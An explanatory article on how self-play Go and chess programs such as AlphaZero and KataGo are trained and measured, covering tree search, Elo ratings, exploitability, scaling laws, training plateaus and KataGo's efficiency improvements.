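# Plateaus and exploitable blind spots in self-play game agents

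## How a game agent learns by playing itself, and how its strength is measured

In self-play, a game program learns from games between copies of itself. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, and KataGo, an open-source Go program, both learned this way and play far better than the best humans. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won 95.7% of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting, though that opponent loses to human amateurs.

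Game programs have long combined a search that looks ahead through possible moves with an evaluation that puts a number on a position. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces this pairing to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. For decades, people wrote most evaluations by hand. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, instead used neural networks that started out by copying human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and used no human games. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero,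 which lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion.

### The rules of Go

Black and White take turns putting a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. A player may also pass. A group is a single stone, or several stones of one colour that touch along the lines, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A group with no liberties comes off the board. According to notes from the University of Alberta, a player puts down a stone, removes any enemy groups that now lack liberties, and only then checks the new stone's own group. So a player can move into a surrounded point if the move captures something. If it captures nothing and leaves the new stone's group without liberties, the move is suicide, which some rule sets forbid.

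An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. If White surrounds a Black group that has one eye and fills all its outside liberties, White can play inside the eye, take the last liberty and capture the group. A group with two eyes is safe, because a White stone played in either eye would have no liberties while Black still had the other eye. A surrounded group that can't make two eyes is usually dead, even while its stones are still on the board, but it can sometimes escape by capturing the stones around it first. The outcome of that race depends on which side runs out of liberties first.

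In Go, some captures of a single stone would let the opponent capture straight back and restore the previous position, and the players could repeat this forever. Go players call this a ko. The superko rule prevents the loop by banning any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

The game ends after two consecutive passes. Under area scoring, as the University of Alberta's notes define it, a player gets one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that reaches only their colour. White also gets a fixed bonus, the komi, for moving second, and a half point in the komi prevents ties. *The game of Go* lists these rules, which are called Tromp-Taylor after John Tromp and Bill Taylor.

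Human players normally stop early, agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Programs that score by the Tromp-Taylor rules skip this step, so a dead stone left on the board counts as a living one. It can also stop the surrounding empty points from scoring for either player, because they now connect to stones of both colours. AlphaGo Zero learned under these rules. KataGo mostly learned under variants that first remove a player's stones from any area that player could not capture with any sequence of moves.

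### One turn of the AlphaZero loop

The neural network takes in a position *s* and outputs a policy **p**, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a value *v*, which forecasts the result for the player to move, from −1 (a sure loss) to +1 (a sure win). In AlphaGo Zero, the input is a stack of 17 grids that show both players' stones over the last eight positions and whose turn it is. The policy has 362 entries, one for each of the 361 intersections and one for passing. The two outputs share most of their layers, though people often speak of a policy network and a value network.

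Before each move, the program runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead of simply playing the move with the highest probability. MCTS builds a tree of future positions from the current one. In each step, called a visit, the search starts at the current position and picks one move after another until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It adds that position and runs the network on it to get a policy and a value. It then uses the value to update the average for every move along the path. If the game is over at that position, the search uses the true result under the rules instead of the network's value.

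On the way down, the search picks the move *a* with the highest score under a formula that goes by the name PUCT:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value, to the player choosing, of all positions that the search has reached through move *a*. P(a) is the probability that the policy gives the move. N(a) is the number of visits to that move, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from this position. The constant c sets how much weight goes to exploring. The second term starts large for moves with a high P(a), shrinks each time the search tries the move, and slowly grows while the search tries other moves. Early on, the choice of move depends largely on the policy, and later it depends mainly on the average values.

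As an invented example, suppose the search has made 100 visits from a position and c is 1.1, the value that *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) gives for KataGo. Move A has a policy probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, so it scores 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 7 visits and an average value of 0.05, so it scores 0.05 + 0.14 = 0.19. The search visits B next, even though B has the lower average value. Move C has a probability of 0.001 and no visits. AlphaGo Zero starts untried moves at Q = 0, so C scores about 0.01. If A's average stays at 0.10, the search won't try C until it has made more than 8,000 visits. In training, AlphaZero used 800 visits per move and AlphaGo Zero used 1,600.

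A strong move could thus go undiscovered forever if the network gives it a very low probability. To counter this, both programs mix random noise into the policy at the top of the tree during self-play. In AlphaGo Zero, noise makes up a quarter of the mixture. The noise applies only to the move about to be played, so moves deeper in the tree keep the low probabilities the network gave them.

When the search stops, the program turns the visit counts into probabilities:

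π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

The sum runs over all moves *b*. The temperature τ controls how much the program varies its moves. At τ = 1, a move with 60% of the visits gets played 60% of the time, and as τ approaches 0, the program always plays the most visited move. AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each self-play game, to vary the games, and a value close to 0 after that.

The same program plays both sides to the end, and the rules give the result *z*: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and, in chess, 0 for a draw. Every position in the game then becomes a training example with two targets. The policy target is π, the spread of visits in that position. The value target is *z*, seen from the side of the player to move. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this loss as small as possible:

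loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result. If the network predicted 0.2 for a player who went on to win, the term adds (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's, which is smallest when the two match. The third term, weighted by a small constant k, keeps the parameters from growing large, which reduces the risk of fitting noise in the data.

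The new network then plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, and a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) replaced the current best one only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played with the latest parameters. KataGo runs the same basic loop, with changes that make it need much less computation.

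Policy targets carry more information than game results. A game of 200 moves yields up to 200 different policy targets but only one result, which is copied onto every position. Wu points out that this result is also noisy. A player who is winning at move 50 can blunder at move 180 and lose, and the position at move 50 is still labeled a loss.

### Why search improves on the network

The loop improves the network only if the search's move probabilities, π, are better than the network's own, **p**. If they were the same, the network would be trained to reproduce its existing output.

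The search should do better than the network alone because it plays out the consequences of moves and, near the end of a game, reaches true results. It also averages the network's evaluations of many positions. Silver and colleagues argue in the AlphaZero paper that the network's errors tend to cancel out over a large part of the tree, whereas the older alpha-beta search, which relies on the single best line for both sides, carries the biggest errors up to the root. But errors cancel only if they point in different directions. If the network misjudges the same feature in the same way in every position below a move, averaging will not remove the mistake.

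Search can make a game agent much stronger. In Silver and colleagues' AlphaGo Zero tournament, the network alone had a rating of 3,055, while the same program with five seconds of search per move had a rating of 5,185. The amount of search also affects how much the agent learns. Wu notes that with very few visits, the search hardly departs from the policy, so the policy has little to learn from it.

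The general name for this scheme is expert iteration, which comes from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017). A slow search, called the expert, finds good moves in particular positions. A fast network, called the apprentice, learns to imitate those moves and generalizes to positions it hasn't seen. The network then guides the next search, making the expert stronger. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes this as a form of approximate policy iteration, an older method that alternates between estimating how good a strategy is and using the estimate to improve it. Expert iteration improves the strategy by searching several moves ahead, while the simplest version of policy iteration looks only one move ahead.

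Anthony and colleagues measured the steps separately in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. They first trained a network to imitate a plain tree search that ran 10,000 simulated games per move. The network played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When the network guided the same search, the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games. The combination ran at half the speed, but this matters little, because doubling the plain search's simulations raised its win rate against the original to only 56%.

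They also tested what the network should imitate. One version learned only which move the search chose, and another learned how often the search visited each move. Their error rates in predicting the chosen move were similar (47.0% and 47.7%), but the second version played about 50 rating points stronger. Visit counts show when two moves are nearly equal, so the network can focus on being accurate in positions where a mistake matters more.

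According to Anthony and colleagues, a round of expert iteration can gain at most the difference in strength between the apprentice and the improved expert, and the quality of the imitation determines how much of that gain the new apprentice achieves. If the search stops finding better moves than the network already prefers, the network can no longer improve by imitating it.

### Elo ratings

Researchers usually report a program's strength as an Elo rating, a number fitted to game results so that differences between ratings predict win rates. If players A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), then:

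P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

With a gap of 200 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316, and the stronger player wins 1/1.316, about 76% of games. With 400 points it is 0.1, and the stronger player wins 1/1.1, about 91%. The 97% in Hex corresponds to roughly 600 points. (The AlphaGo Zero paper prints the formula with *e* where the 10 should be. That would make 200 points worth only 62%, but Silver and colleagues themselves put such a gap at 75%, which fits the base of ten.)

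The Elo scale can also be described with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength γ so that A beats B with probability γ(A) / (γ(A) + γ(B)). Neumann and Gros (2024) note in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that Elo follows the base-ten logarithm of γ. Each 400-point increase in Elo corresponds to a tenfold increase in γ.

Only differences between ratings have meaning, so researchers have to tie the scale to players of known strength. Ratings from self-play alone came out unrealistically high, so Silver and colleagues added AlphaGo's matches against the professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to their data.

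Claims that a program is superhuman often rest on a chain of such comparisons. Wang and colleagues started from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and assumed that it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time. They then used rating gaps between programs to estimate KataGo's rating. They put its strongest network of the time at about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional, and at about 4,500 with 512 visits per move, compared with 3,845 for the top human. The 90% assumption is a little generous, since 20 straight wins only support a win rate above roughly 83% with 95% confidence, but KataGo's lead of more than 600 points with search allows for a large error.

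A bigger assumption is that a single number can describe each player's strength. If A is rated 200 points above B and B is 200 above C, Elo predicts that A will beat C about 91% of the time. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. A player who always picks rock, one who always picks paper and one who always picks scissors would all get the same rating after playing each other, so the formula would predict even odds for matches that always have the same winner. This pattern is called non-transitivity.

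### Best response and exploitability

Suppose that a player's strategy is fixed, and an opponent may study it for as long as they like. The strategy that does best against it is the best response. Exploitability is how much the best response gains beyond the value of the game, meaning the result under perfect play by both sides:

exploitability(σ) = max u(τ, σ) − u*

Here σ is the fixed strategy, u(τ, σ) is the average payoff of an opponent who plays τ against it, the maximum is over every possible τ, and u* is the value of the game for that opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, u* is 0. A player who always picks rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always picks paper wins every game. A player who picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always picks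 paper gains 0.25 per game on average. A player who picks all three with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for Go, which has around 10^172 possible positions, because it would mean checking every counter-strategy. Researchers can instead train an adversary, a program meant only to beat one fixed program, the victim. The adversary's results give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, since the best response does at least as well. Wang and colleagues report a 72% win rate against KataGo at ten million visits per move. If each side plays each colour equally often, perfect players would split their games, so this puts KataGo's exploitability at 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44 or more, where the maximum is 1. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that a program is hard to exploit, because a better attack may exist.

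A high figure is not surprising in itself, because no program plays Go perfectly and an opponent with unlimited knowledge could punish every losing mistake. Wang and colleagues therefore also measure the computing power an attack needs and look for adversaries that lose to players weaker than the victim. Such an adversary must be exploiting a specific weakness, since it isn't good at the game in general.

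A rating reflects a player's average results against the opponents it has met, while exploitability measures how badly it would do against the opponent best able to beat it, and the two can rank players in opposite orders. In a rock-paper-scissors club where 60% of the members always pick scissors and the rest are evenly split between rock and paper, a newcomer who always picks rock wins 60% of games and loses 20%. That newcomer goes to the top of the ratings but is as exploitable as a player can be. A newcomer who picks at random breaks even with everyone on average and gets a middling rating, but can't be exploited at all. The ratings that Wang and colleagues used to compare KataGo's networks come from games among those networks, so a weakness that none of them attacks won't lower a network's rating, however many games they play.

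## Why ratings flatten as training goes on

A self-play program gains most of its rating early. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after 300,000 training steps. The next 400,000 steps added perhaps another hundred points. This happens partly because of how the program learns and partly because of the settings its developers chose. In chess, the Elo scale also contributes to the slowdown.

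### The gap between the network and its search

The network learns its policy from the difference between its own move probabilities and those of the search. To produce a policy, it gives every move a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Under the cross-entropy loss, training pushes the raw score of a move *a* up or down in proportion to:

π(a) − p(a)

Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of 0.30 and the search gives it 60% of its visits. The push toward that move is the difference, 0.30. Later in training, the network gives the move a probability of 0.58 and the search gives it 62% of its visits, so the push is down to 0.04.

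The search improves along with the network, so the gap between them stays open for a while. Near the end of a game, even an untrained program's search reaches real wins and losses. Once the network has learned to evaluate those positions, a search that starts a few moves earlier gets better evaluations from it, and the improvement spreads back towards the opening.

Learning can stop while the network alone is still much weaker than the network with search. After training, AlphaGo Zero's network alone was still about 2,100 rating points weaker than the full program. Much of what a search finds is true of only one position. For example, a group may win a capturing race by a single liberty, and one extra stone could reverse the result. A network of limited size can learn patterns that recur across games, but it can't store the result of every race. The rating stops rising when the search no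 longer finds anything the network can learn.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search. On a 9×9 Hex board, each tenfold increase in training compute let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until the search was down to a single visit.

The value half of the network has a different problem, which is noise. Its target is the final result *z*, and in a game without draws the average squared error splits into two parts:

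average of (z − v)² = (m − v)² + (1 − m²)

Part of a network's error in predicting game results is a mistake that training can correct, and the rest is chance. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a player who wins 55% of games from a certain kind of position has an average result of 0.1. A network that predicts 0 for those positions has an average squared error of 1.00, of which training can remove only 0.01. It takes about 400 games to distinguish an average of 0.1 from 0 with reasonable confidence, and about 1,600 to do the same for 0.05. Early in training, the mistakes are large and a few games are enough to detect them. Later, halving the remaining mistake takes about four times as many games.

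### What can hold a run back

Ratings can flatten because a small network lacks the capacity to improve further. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four, where players drop pieces into a grid and try to line up four, and Pentago, where they try to line up five and each turn ends with a quarter of the board being rotated. The networks had hidden layers between 4 and 256 neurons wide. After 10,000 training steps, when more training made little difference, the small networks had lower ratings than the large ones.

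The search budget sets another limit. If it takes 5,000 visits to recognize a trap, a program that makes 800 visits per move will usually miss it. Its opponent is a copy that misses it too, so the game results won't correct the mistake. A larger budget finds more, but with the same compute, doubling the visits halves the number of games. Larger budgets also bring diminishing returns. When Jones varied the search of trained 9×9 Hex networks from 1 visit to 512, their ratings followed an S-curve, rising steeply in the middle and flattening at the top.

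Training settings can stall a run before the network reaches its full strength. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the network's parameters. A high rate speeds up progress at first, but later the parameters keep overshooting, and the rating stays below what the network could reach. Lowering the rate lets them settle, often with a jump in strength. DeepMind lowered AlphaZero's rate three times, from 0.2 to 0.0002. Other settings matter too. Neumann and Gros left almost all of theirs at default values, but they chose separately for each game how many moves an agent should vary its play before always picking the most visited move, because this could drastically change how well the agents learned. They chose 15 moves for Connect Four and 5 for Pentago.

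Finally, a program may have little left to gain because it already plays almost perfectly. Neumann and Gros's largest Connect Four agents came within 10 points of a solver, a program that works out the best move exactly. Jones's best Hex agents split their games with MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

These causes can produce the same flat curve, so researchers have to change one thing at a time to tell them apart. If a larger network learns more from the same games, the old one was too small. If the rating jumps after a cut in the learning rate, the rate was too high. Only a comparison with a solver can show that a program has reached perfect play, and nobody has a solver for chess or full-size Go.

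### The training curves of four Go and chess programs

AlphaGo Zero's three-day run used a network of 20 blocks, each a pair of layers with a shortcut around it. After 36 hours, it passed the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. DeepMind then trained a 40-block network for 40 days on 29 million games, about six times as many as in the first run. The resulting program, rated 5,185, beat AlphaGo Master, a strong earlier version, by 89 games to 11. The method could therefore improve beyond the level it reached in three days, but comparing the two runs doesn't separate the effect of the larger network from that of longer training.

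AlphaZero passed its reference opponents in less than two hours (110,000 steps) in shogi, four hours (300,000 steps) in chess and eight hours (165,000 steps) in Go. All three runs continued to 700,000 steps. The finished chess program scored 64% against Stockfish, counting draws as half, which is a lead of 100 rating points. So the last 400,000 steps, more than half the training, added roughly that many. This estimate is crude, because the training curve comes from games at one second per move, while the match allowed a minute, and AlphaZero benefited more than Stockfish from extra time. In Go, the finished program beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, a lead of 70 points. Silver and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero eventually trained for 100 times as long, and that they did not repeat this.

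ELF OpenGo, an open-source version of the same method, trained for two weeks on 2,000 GPUs, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). Its ability to predict human moves stopped improving early on, while its playing strength kept rising. This makes sense for a program surpassing human level, since better play often means playing less like a human. It also means that a flat curve on a substitute measure is weak evidence of how strength is changing. Neumann and Gros used a much better measure, their networks' prediction error on positions labeled by a solver, but it was also a poor guide to how playing strength grew with network size.

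Leela Zero, another open-source program, relied on volunteers who donated GPU time. Its rating stalled repeatedly, and its developers restarted progress by moving to larger networks, which suggests that the smaller networks had reached their capacity. But Wu points out that Leela Zero at various times used data from stronger ELF OpenGo networks, which probably sped up its learning, so its rating curve doesn't isolate the effect of self-play.

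Slow progress can also look like a stall because of how developers test new checkpoints. AlphaGo Zero required a new checkpoint to win more than 55% of its games against the current best, which corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points. A checkpoint that was really 20 points better would win about 53% of games on average, and would pass a 400-game test only about one time in five. Games between closely related checkpoints, however, can inflate the measured gains.

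### Scaling laws

Jones measured how rating depends on compute by training about 200 networks to play Hex, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 checkpoints and played them against each other, with 1,024 games per pairing. He set the rating of perfect play at zero, so weaker players have negative ratings.

Each run followed an S-curve. It began at random play, climbed, and levelled off at a height that depended on the network. Jones then took the best rating that any run had reached with a given amount of compute. Between random and perfect play, these best ratings follow a simple formula:

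Elo = 510 · log₁₀(C) − 430 · b − 4,400

*C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and *b* is the width of the board. On a 9×9 board, 10¹⁵ operations give a rating of −620 and 10¹⁶ give −110. The predicted rating reaches zero at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, and more compute doesn't raise it further. Adding one to the board's width multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Formulas fitted to the small boards predicted the results on larger boards well. The curves were smooth, although Jones had wondered whether ratings would jump when a network discovered a key insight.

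The straight line on a logarithmic scale is a power law in disguise. Elo is 400 times the base-ten logarithm of γ, the strength in the Bradley-Terry model. If each tenfold increase in compute adds *c* points, then:

400 · log₁₀(γ) = c · log₁₀(C) + constant

γ ∝ C^α, with α = c/400

For two players A and B that have spent their compute equally well, this gives:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + (C_B/C_A)^α)

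Jones's slope of about 500 points per tenfold increase means an α of 1.25, so a player with twice its opponent's compute should win 70% of games. Jones puts the figure at two thirds and compares it to a toy game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins exactly two thirds of the time. Jones suggests that training may fill a pool of strategies in proportion to compute, with the win going to the player who finds the better strategy, but he admits that the match may be a coincidence. Neumann and Gros point out that two thirds would require an α of 1, or 400 points per tenfold increase, which is less than the 500 or so that Jones measured.

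Neumann and Gros's own experiments covered 1,326 agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago, and they repeated every training set-up six times. When compute was plentiful, strength grew with the number of network parameters N as N^0.88 in Connect Four and N^0.87 in Pentago. When they chose the best network size for each compute budget C, strength grew as C^0.55 in both games. This adds 220 rating points per tenfold increase in compute, less than half of Jones's slope. An agent with twice its opponent's compute wins only 59% of games. Neumann and Gros don't know why their results differ from Jones's. The games are different, and Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider, while they only made theirs wider.

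The table shows what higher ratings cost under each law. The starting agent has used one unit of training compute.

| Gain in rating | Total compute, Hex (500 points per tenfold increase) | Total compute, Connect Four and Pentago (220 points per tenfold increase) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| 400 | 6.3 | 66 |
| 600 | 16 | 530 |
| 800 | 40 | 4,300 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 35,000 |

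If a Hex agent has trained for one day on fixed hardware, gaining its next 200 rating points takes another day and a half. The fifth gain of 200 points takes 60 days. Each gain still means a 76% win rate over the previous level.

Neumann and Gros also derived the best way to split a compute budget between a larger network and more training. The best network size grows with compute C as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.63. With ten times the compute, the network should be about four times as large, and the rest should go into more self-play. A developer with a fixed compute budget should therefore stop training long before the rating levels off, because by then a larger network would have made better use of the same compute.

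By this rule, the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were far too small, by up to a factor of 100. Neumann and Gros see a possible sign of this in the long, nearly flat tails of both programs' training curves. Applying the rule to these programs is a big extrapolation, from simple networks on small games to deep networks on Go, chess and shogi. Small networks also have an advantage, because they run faster and let the program search more positions in the time it has for a move. In a later paper, Neumann and Gros connect the scaling laws to how often different positions occur.

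### Slow progress and real plateaus

Under a logarithmic law, progress looks as if it were stopping even when nothing has gone wrong. With Jones's slope, a program gains 150 points between day 1 and day 2 of training, 21 between day 10 and day 11, and 5 between day 40 and day 41. Plotted against days, the curve seems to flatten out. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, it is a straight line. (A single run will fall below this line sooner or later, because the law assumes that the network grows with the budget.)

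At a real plateau, doubling the compute in the same set-up adds little or nothing. Testing for a plateau takes many games. When Wu played KataGo against ELF OpenGo for 400 games, the measured gap had a margin of error of about 36 points. With a match of that size, a gain of 5 points a day would take about a week to detect. A few flat days in a long run are therefore weak evidence of a plateau. A doubling of compute that produced no gain would be strong evidence, because the law predicts a gain of 150 points.

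The remedy for a flattening rating depends on the cause. If progress has slowed logarithmically, a developer can keep improving the program by using more compute or by making it learn more from each game. At a real plateau, more of the same training won't help, and the developer has to change the network, the search or the settings. A program that already plays perfectly cannot improve.

### How far the best programs are from perfect play

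In chess, the Elo scale makes it hard to see how much a program can still improve. After training, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, a lead of only 100 points. In shogi, it beat the champion program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, a lead of about 400 points. The chess lead is smaller, even though AlphaZero lost no games, because a draw counts as half a win. Silver and colleagues note that the many draws in top-level chess compress the scale.

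Most experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw. If so, a program that drew 90% of its games against a perfect player and lost the other 10% would be rated only 35 points lower. It could halve its losing mistakes and gain fewer than 20 points. A flat rating curve in chess may therefore mean that the program is close to perfect, or that its usual opponents can't punish its remaining mistakes.

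Go with a half-point komi has no draws, so draws don't compress its rating scale. The best programs are still not perfect. KataGo's rating has kept rising over years of public training, and Wang and colleagues' adversary beat it most of the time even when KataGo used ten million visits per move. We can't tell from either fact how many points KataGo loses through mistakes in an ordinary game.

Go players also measure differences in strength with handicap stones, which the weaker player places before the game starts. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, played a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul, starting each game with two handicap stones. According to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), two stones are worth a lead of about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not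 compute during Shin's turns.

Shin lost the first game on July 17, resigning after 245 moves, according to 이 (2026) in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*. Two days later he changed his approach, opening with a long, well-known corner sequence that filled part of the board and left KataGo less space to catch up. KataGo fought back in the middle of the game, and Shin later said he had thought for a time that he would lose, but he won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours. On July 21 he won the third game by 11.5 points in 221 moves, and the match 2–1, according to 강 (2026) in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits his strategy of avoiding fights and building territory.

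If the handicap was worth 17 points, KataGo made up about 12 of them in the second game and 5 or 6 in the third. These numbers probably understate its advantage, because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points to keep the position simple. KataGo also chose its moves by searching against a copy of itself. A program built to win handicap games would look for positions in which a human is likely to make a mistake, even if a perfect opponent could punish the attempt.

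Three games are too few to estimate the odds precisely. With two wins out of three, a 95% confidence interval for Shin's chance of winning a game at this handicap runs from 9% to 99%. If his true chance were only 25%, he would still win at least two of three games about one time in six. The result fits an even contest or a clear advantage for either side.

The match is also consistent with KataGo's superhuman rating. Wang and colleagues estimate that the best human would win about 2% of even games against KataGo at 512 visits per move. Shin's wins show that a two-stone handicap and a large time advantage can be enough to overcome that gap.

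The match also doesn't measure how far KataGo is from perfect play, since neither player was perfect. Go players used to guess that a top professional would need about three stones against a perfect opponent, though nobody can test this without a perfect player. If that were right, and if two stones really made the match with KataGo even, the program would be about one stone short of perfection. The gap between Shin and KataGo is easier to measure. About 100 games at two stones would be enough to estimate Shin's win rate to within 10 percentage points.

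## How KataGo cut the cost of self-play, and what moved its strength later

Self-play training in Go took a lot of computing power at first. DeepMind's main AlphaZero run for Go took about 41 TPU-years (a TPU-year is one TPU, Google's own AI chip, running for a year). Facebook's ELF OpenGo took about 74 GPU-years. In 2019, David Wu's KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo after 1.4 GPU-years. Wu kept AlphaZero's self-play loop but changed how the program divides up its search, what the network learns to predict and what information it receives.

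### Changes that would work in other games

The value network gets only one noisy result per game, so it learns most from many games with little search, but the policy network needs long searches. AlphaZero's fixed 800 visits per move is a compromise between the two.

Wu's playout cap randomization (a playout is a visit) avoids much of this conflict. On a random quarter of turns, KataGo makes a full search, at first with 600 visits. On the others it makes a fast search with 100 visits and no exploration noise, to play as well as it can. Only the turns with a full search become training examples. A move takes 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 visits on average. For the same compute, KataGo plays 2.7 times as many games as it would with 600 visits on every move, and records two thirds as many policy targets. Wu also tried fixed budgets of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600 visits, and KataGo learned more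 slowly with all of them.

Two further changes, forced playouts and policy target pruning, deal with exploration. The noise at the top of the tree gets the search to try unlikely moves, but a good move can look bad on its first evaluation, and the search then drops it. KataGo therefore gives each move that it has tried at least this many visits:

n(a) = √(2 · P(a) · N)

P(a) is the move's probability after the noise is added, and N is the total number of visits. A move with a probability of 2% gets at least 5 of 600 visits. Because the minimum grows with the square root of N, it is a smaller share of the visits in longer searches.

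Most moves explored because of the noise are bad, but AlphaZero's network still learns to imitate the visits they receive. KataGo removes these visits from the policy target after the search, so the network can learn from what the search found without copying the noise. It subtracts up to n(a) visits from every move except the most visited one, but stops before the move's PUCT score reaches that of the most visited move. Bad moves therefore lose their forced visits, while good moves keep most of their visits because removing more would raise their scores too high.

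Global pooling changes the network itself. AlphaZero's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighboring points. The convolutions in KataGo's first network, which had six blocks, could carry information at most 14 points in any direction, too few to cross the board, whose opposite edges are 18 points apart. Larger networks can carry information across the whole board, but only layer by layer. A pooling layer instead takes averages and maximums over the entire board and feeds them back to every point. This helps with kos, where a player who can't recapture at once looks for a threat elsewhere, so the best move in one corner can depend on a fight in another. Wu adds that strong players in many games choose simple moves when ahead and complicated ones when behind, which also requires a view of the whole board.

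KataGo's network also predicts the opponent's next move. This prediction is an auxiliary target, an extra training task that makes the network learn more from each position, and the program never uses it in play. It adds almost no computation because the search on the next turn already produces the answer.

### Changes specific to Go

Other auxiliary targets use the scoring rules of Go. KataGo's network predicts who will own each point of the board at the end of the game, and the winning margin. If a player loses because of a misjudged corner, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged. The ownership target locates the error in that corner, so the network should need fewer games to correct it. Wu suggests that when an outcome is made up of smaller events, the network should be trained to predict those as well. This approach may also apply outside Go.

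KataGo's network also receives information that AlphaZero's network had to compute from the positions of the stones. These inputs mark stones with one, two or three liberties, areas that a player can't lose even by passing forever, and stones that an opponent can capture in a ladder. A ladder is a series of capture threats that can run across the whole board, which makes it hard for a convolutional network to follow. Two small rules also shorten the end of the game. KataGo still started from random play and used no human games.

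### What each change contributed

Wu measured the effects of the changes with ablations, training runs that leave out one component and keep the rest. Each ran for about two days. For example, the version without global pooling was rated 1,153 at that point, compared with 1,329 for the full version. It had used 1.60 times as much compute as the full version needed to reach 1,153, so Wu gives global pooling a factor of 1.60.

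| Component left out | Rating lost after two days | Speed-up from the component |
|---|---:|---:|
| Playout cap randomization | 87 | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts and policy target pruning | 53 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | 190 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and endgame rules | 161 | 1.55 |

The gains from the four general changes multiply to about 3.6x, and those from the two Go-specific changes to about 2.6x, for a total gain of 9.1x. No single change accounts for most of it.

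Multiplying the factors assumes that the changes work independently, but Wu removed only one component at a time from the full program. If two components partly do the same job, removing either one makes little difference, and the product understates their joint effect. If one component works only because of another, the product counts the same gain twice. Wu suspects that 9.1 is too low, because several components were still becoming more useful when the ablations ended.

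### What the 50-fold figure compares

KataGo's main 2019 run took 19 days on an average of 26 to 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. ELF OpenGo trained for two weeks on 2,000 GPUs of the same type, or 74 GPU-years, which is about 53 times as much. Wu also estimated how many network evaluations each program made in self-play, adjusted for network size, and again got a factor of about 50.

At the end, KataGo was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo. It won 239 of 400 games when both sides had 1,600 visits per move, and 254 of 400 when both had 7.5 seconds. The 50-fold figure therefore refers to the compute needed to reach one particular level, ELF OpenGo's final strength.

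Nobody has measured the same ratio for AlphaZero. DeepMind never released AlphaZero's networks, so Wu couldn't play against them, and he couldn't afford the thousands of chips needed to repeat the original training. Comparing TPU-years with GPU-years doesn't help, because the chips differ. ELF OpenGo used AlphaZero's method but may have been a less efficient version of it. Against Leela Zero, a volunteer project, Wu found a factor of only about 10. That estimate is also rough, because Leela Zero had bugs early on, used some of ELF's data, and had a final network with twice as many blocks as KataGo's.

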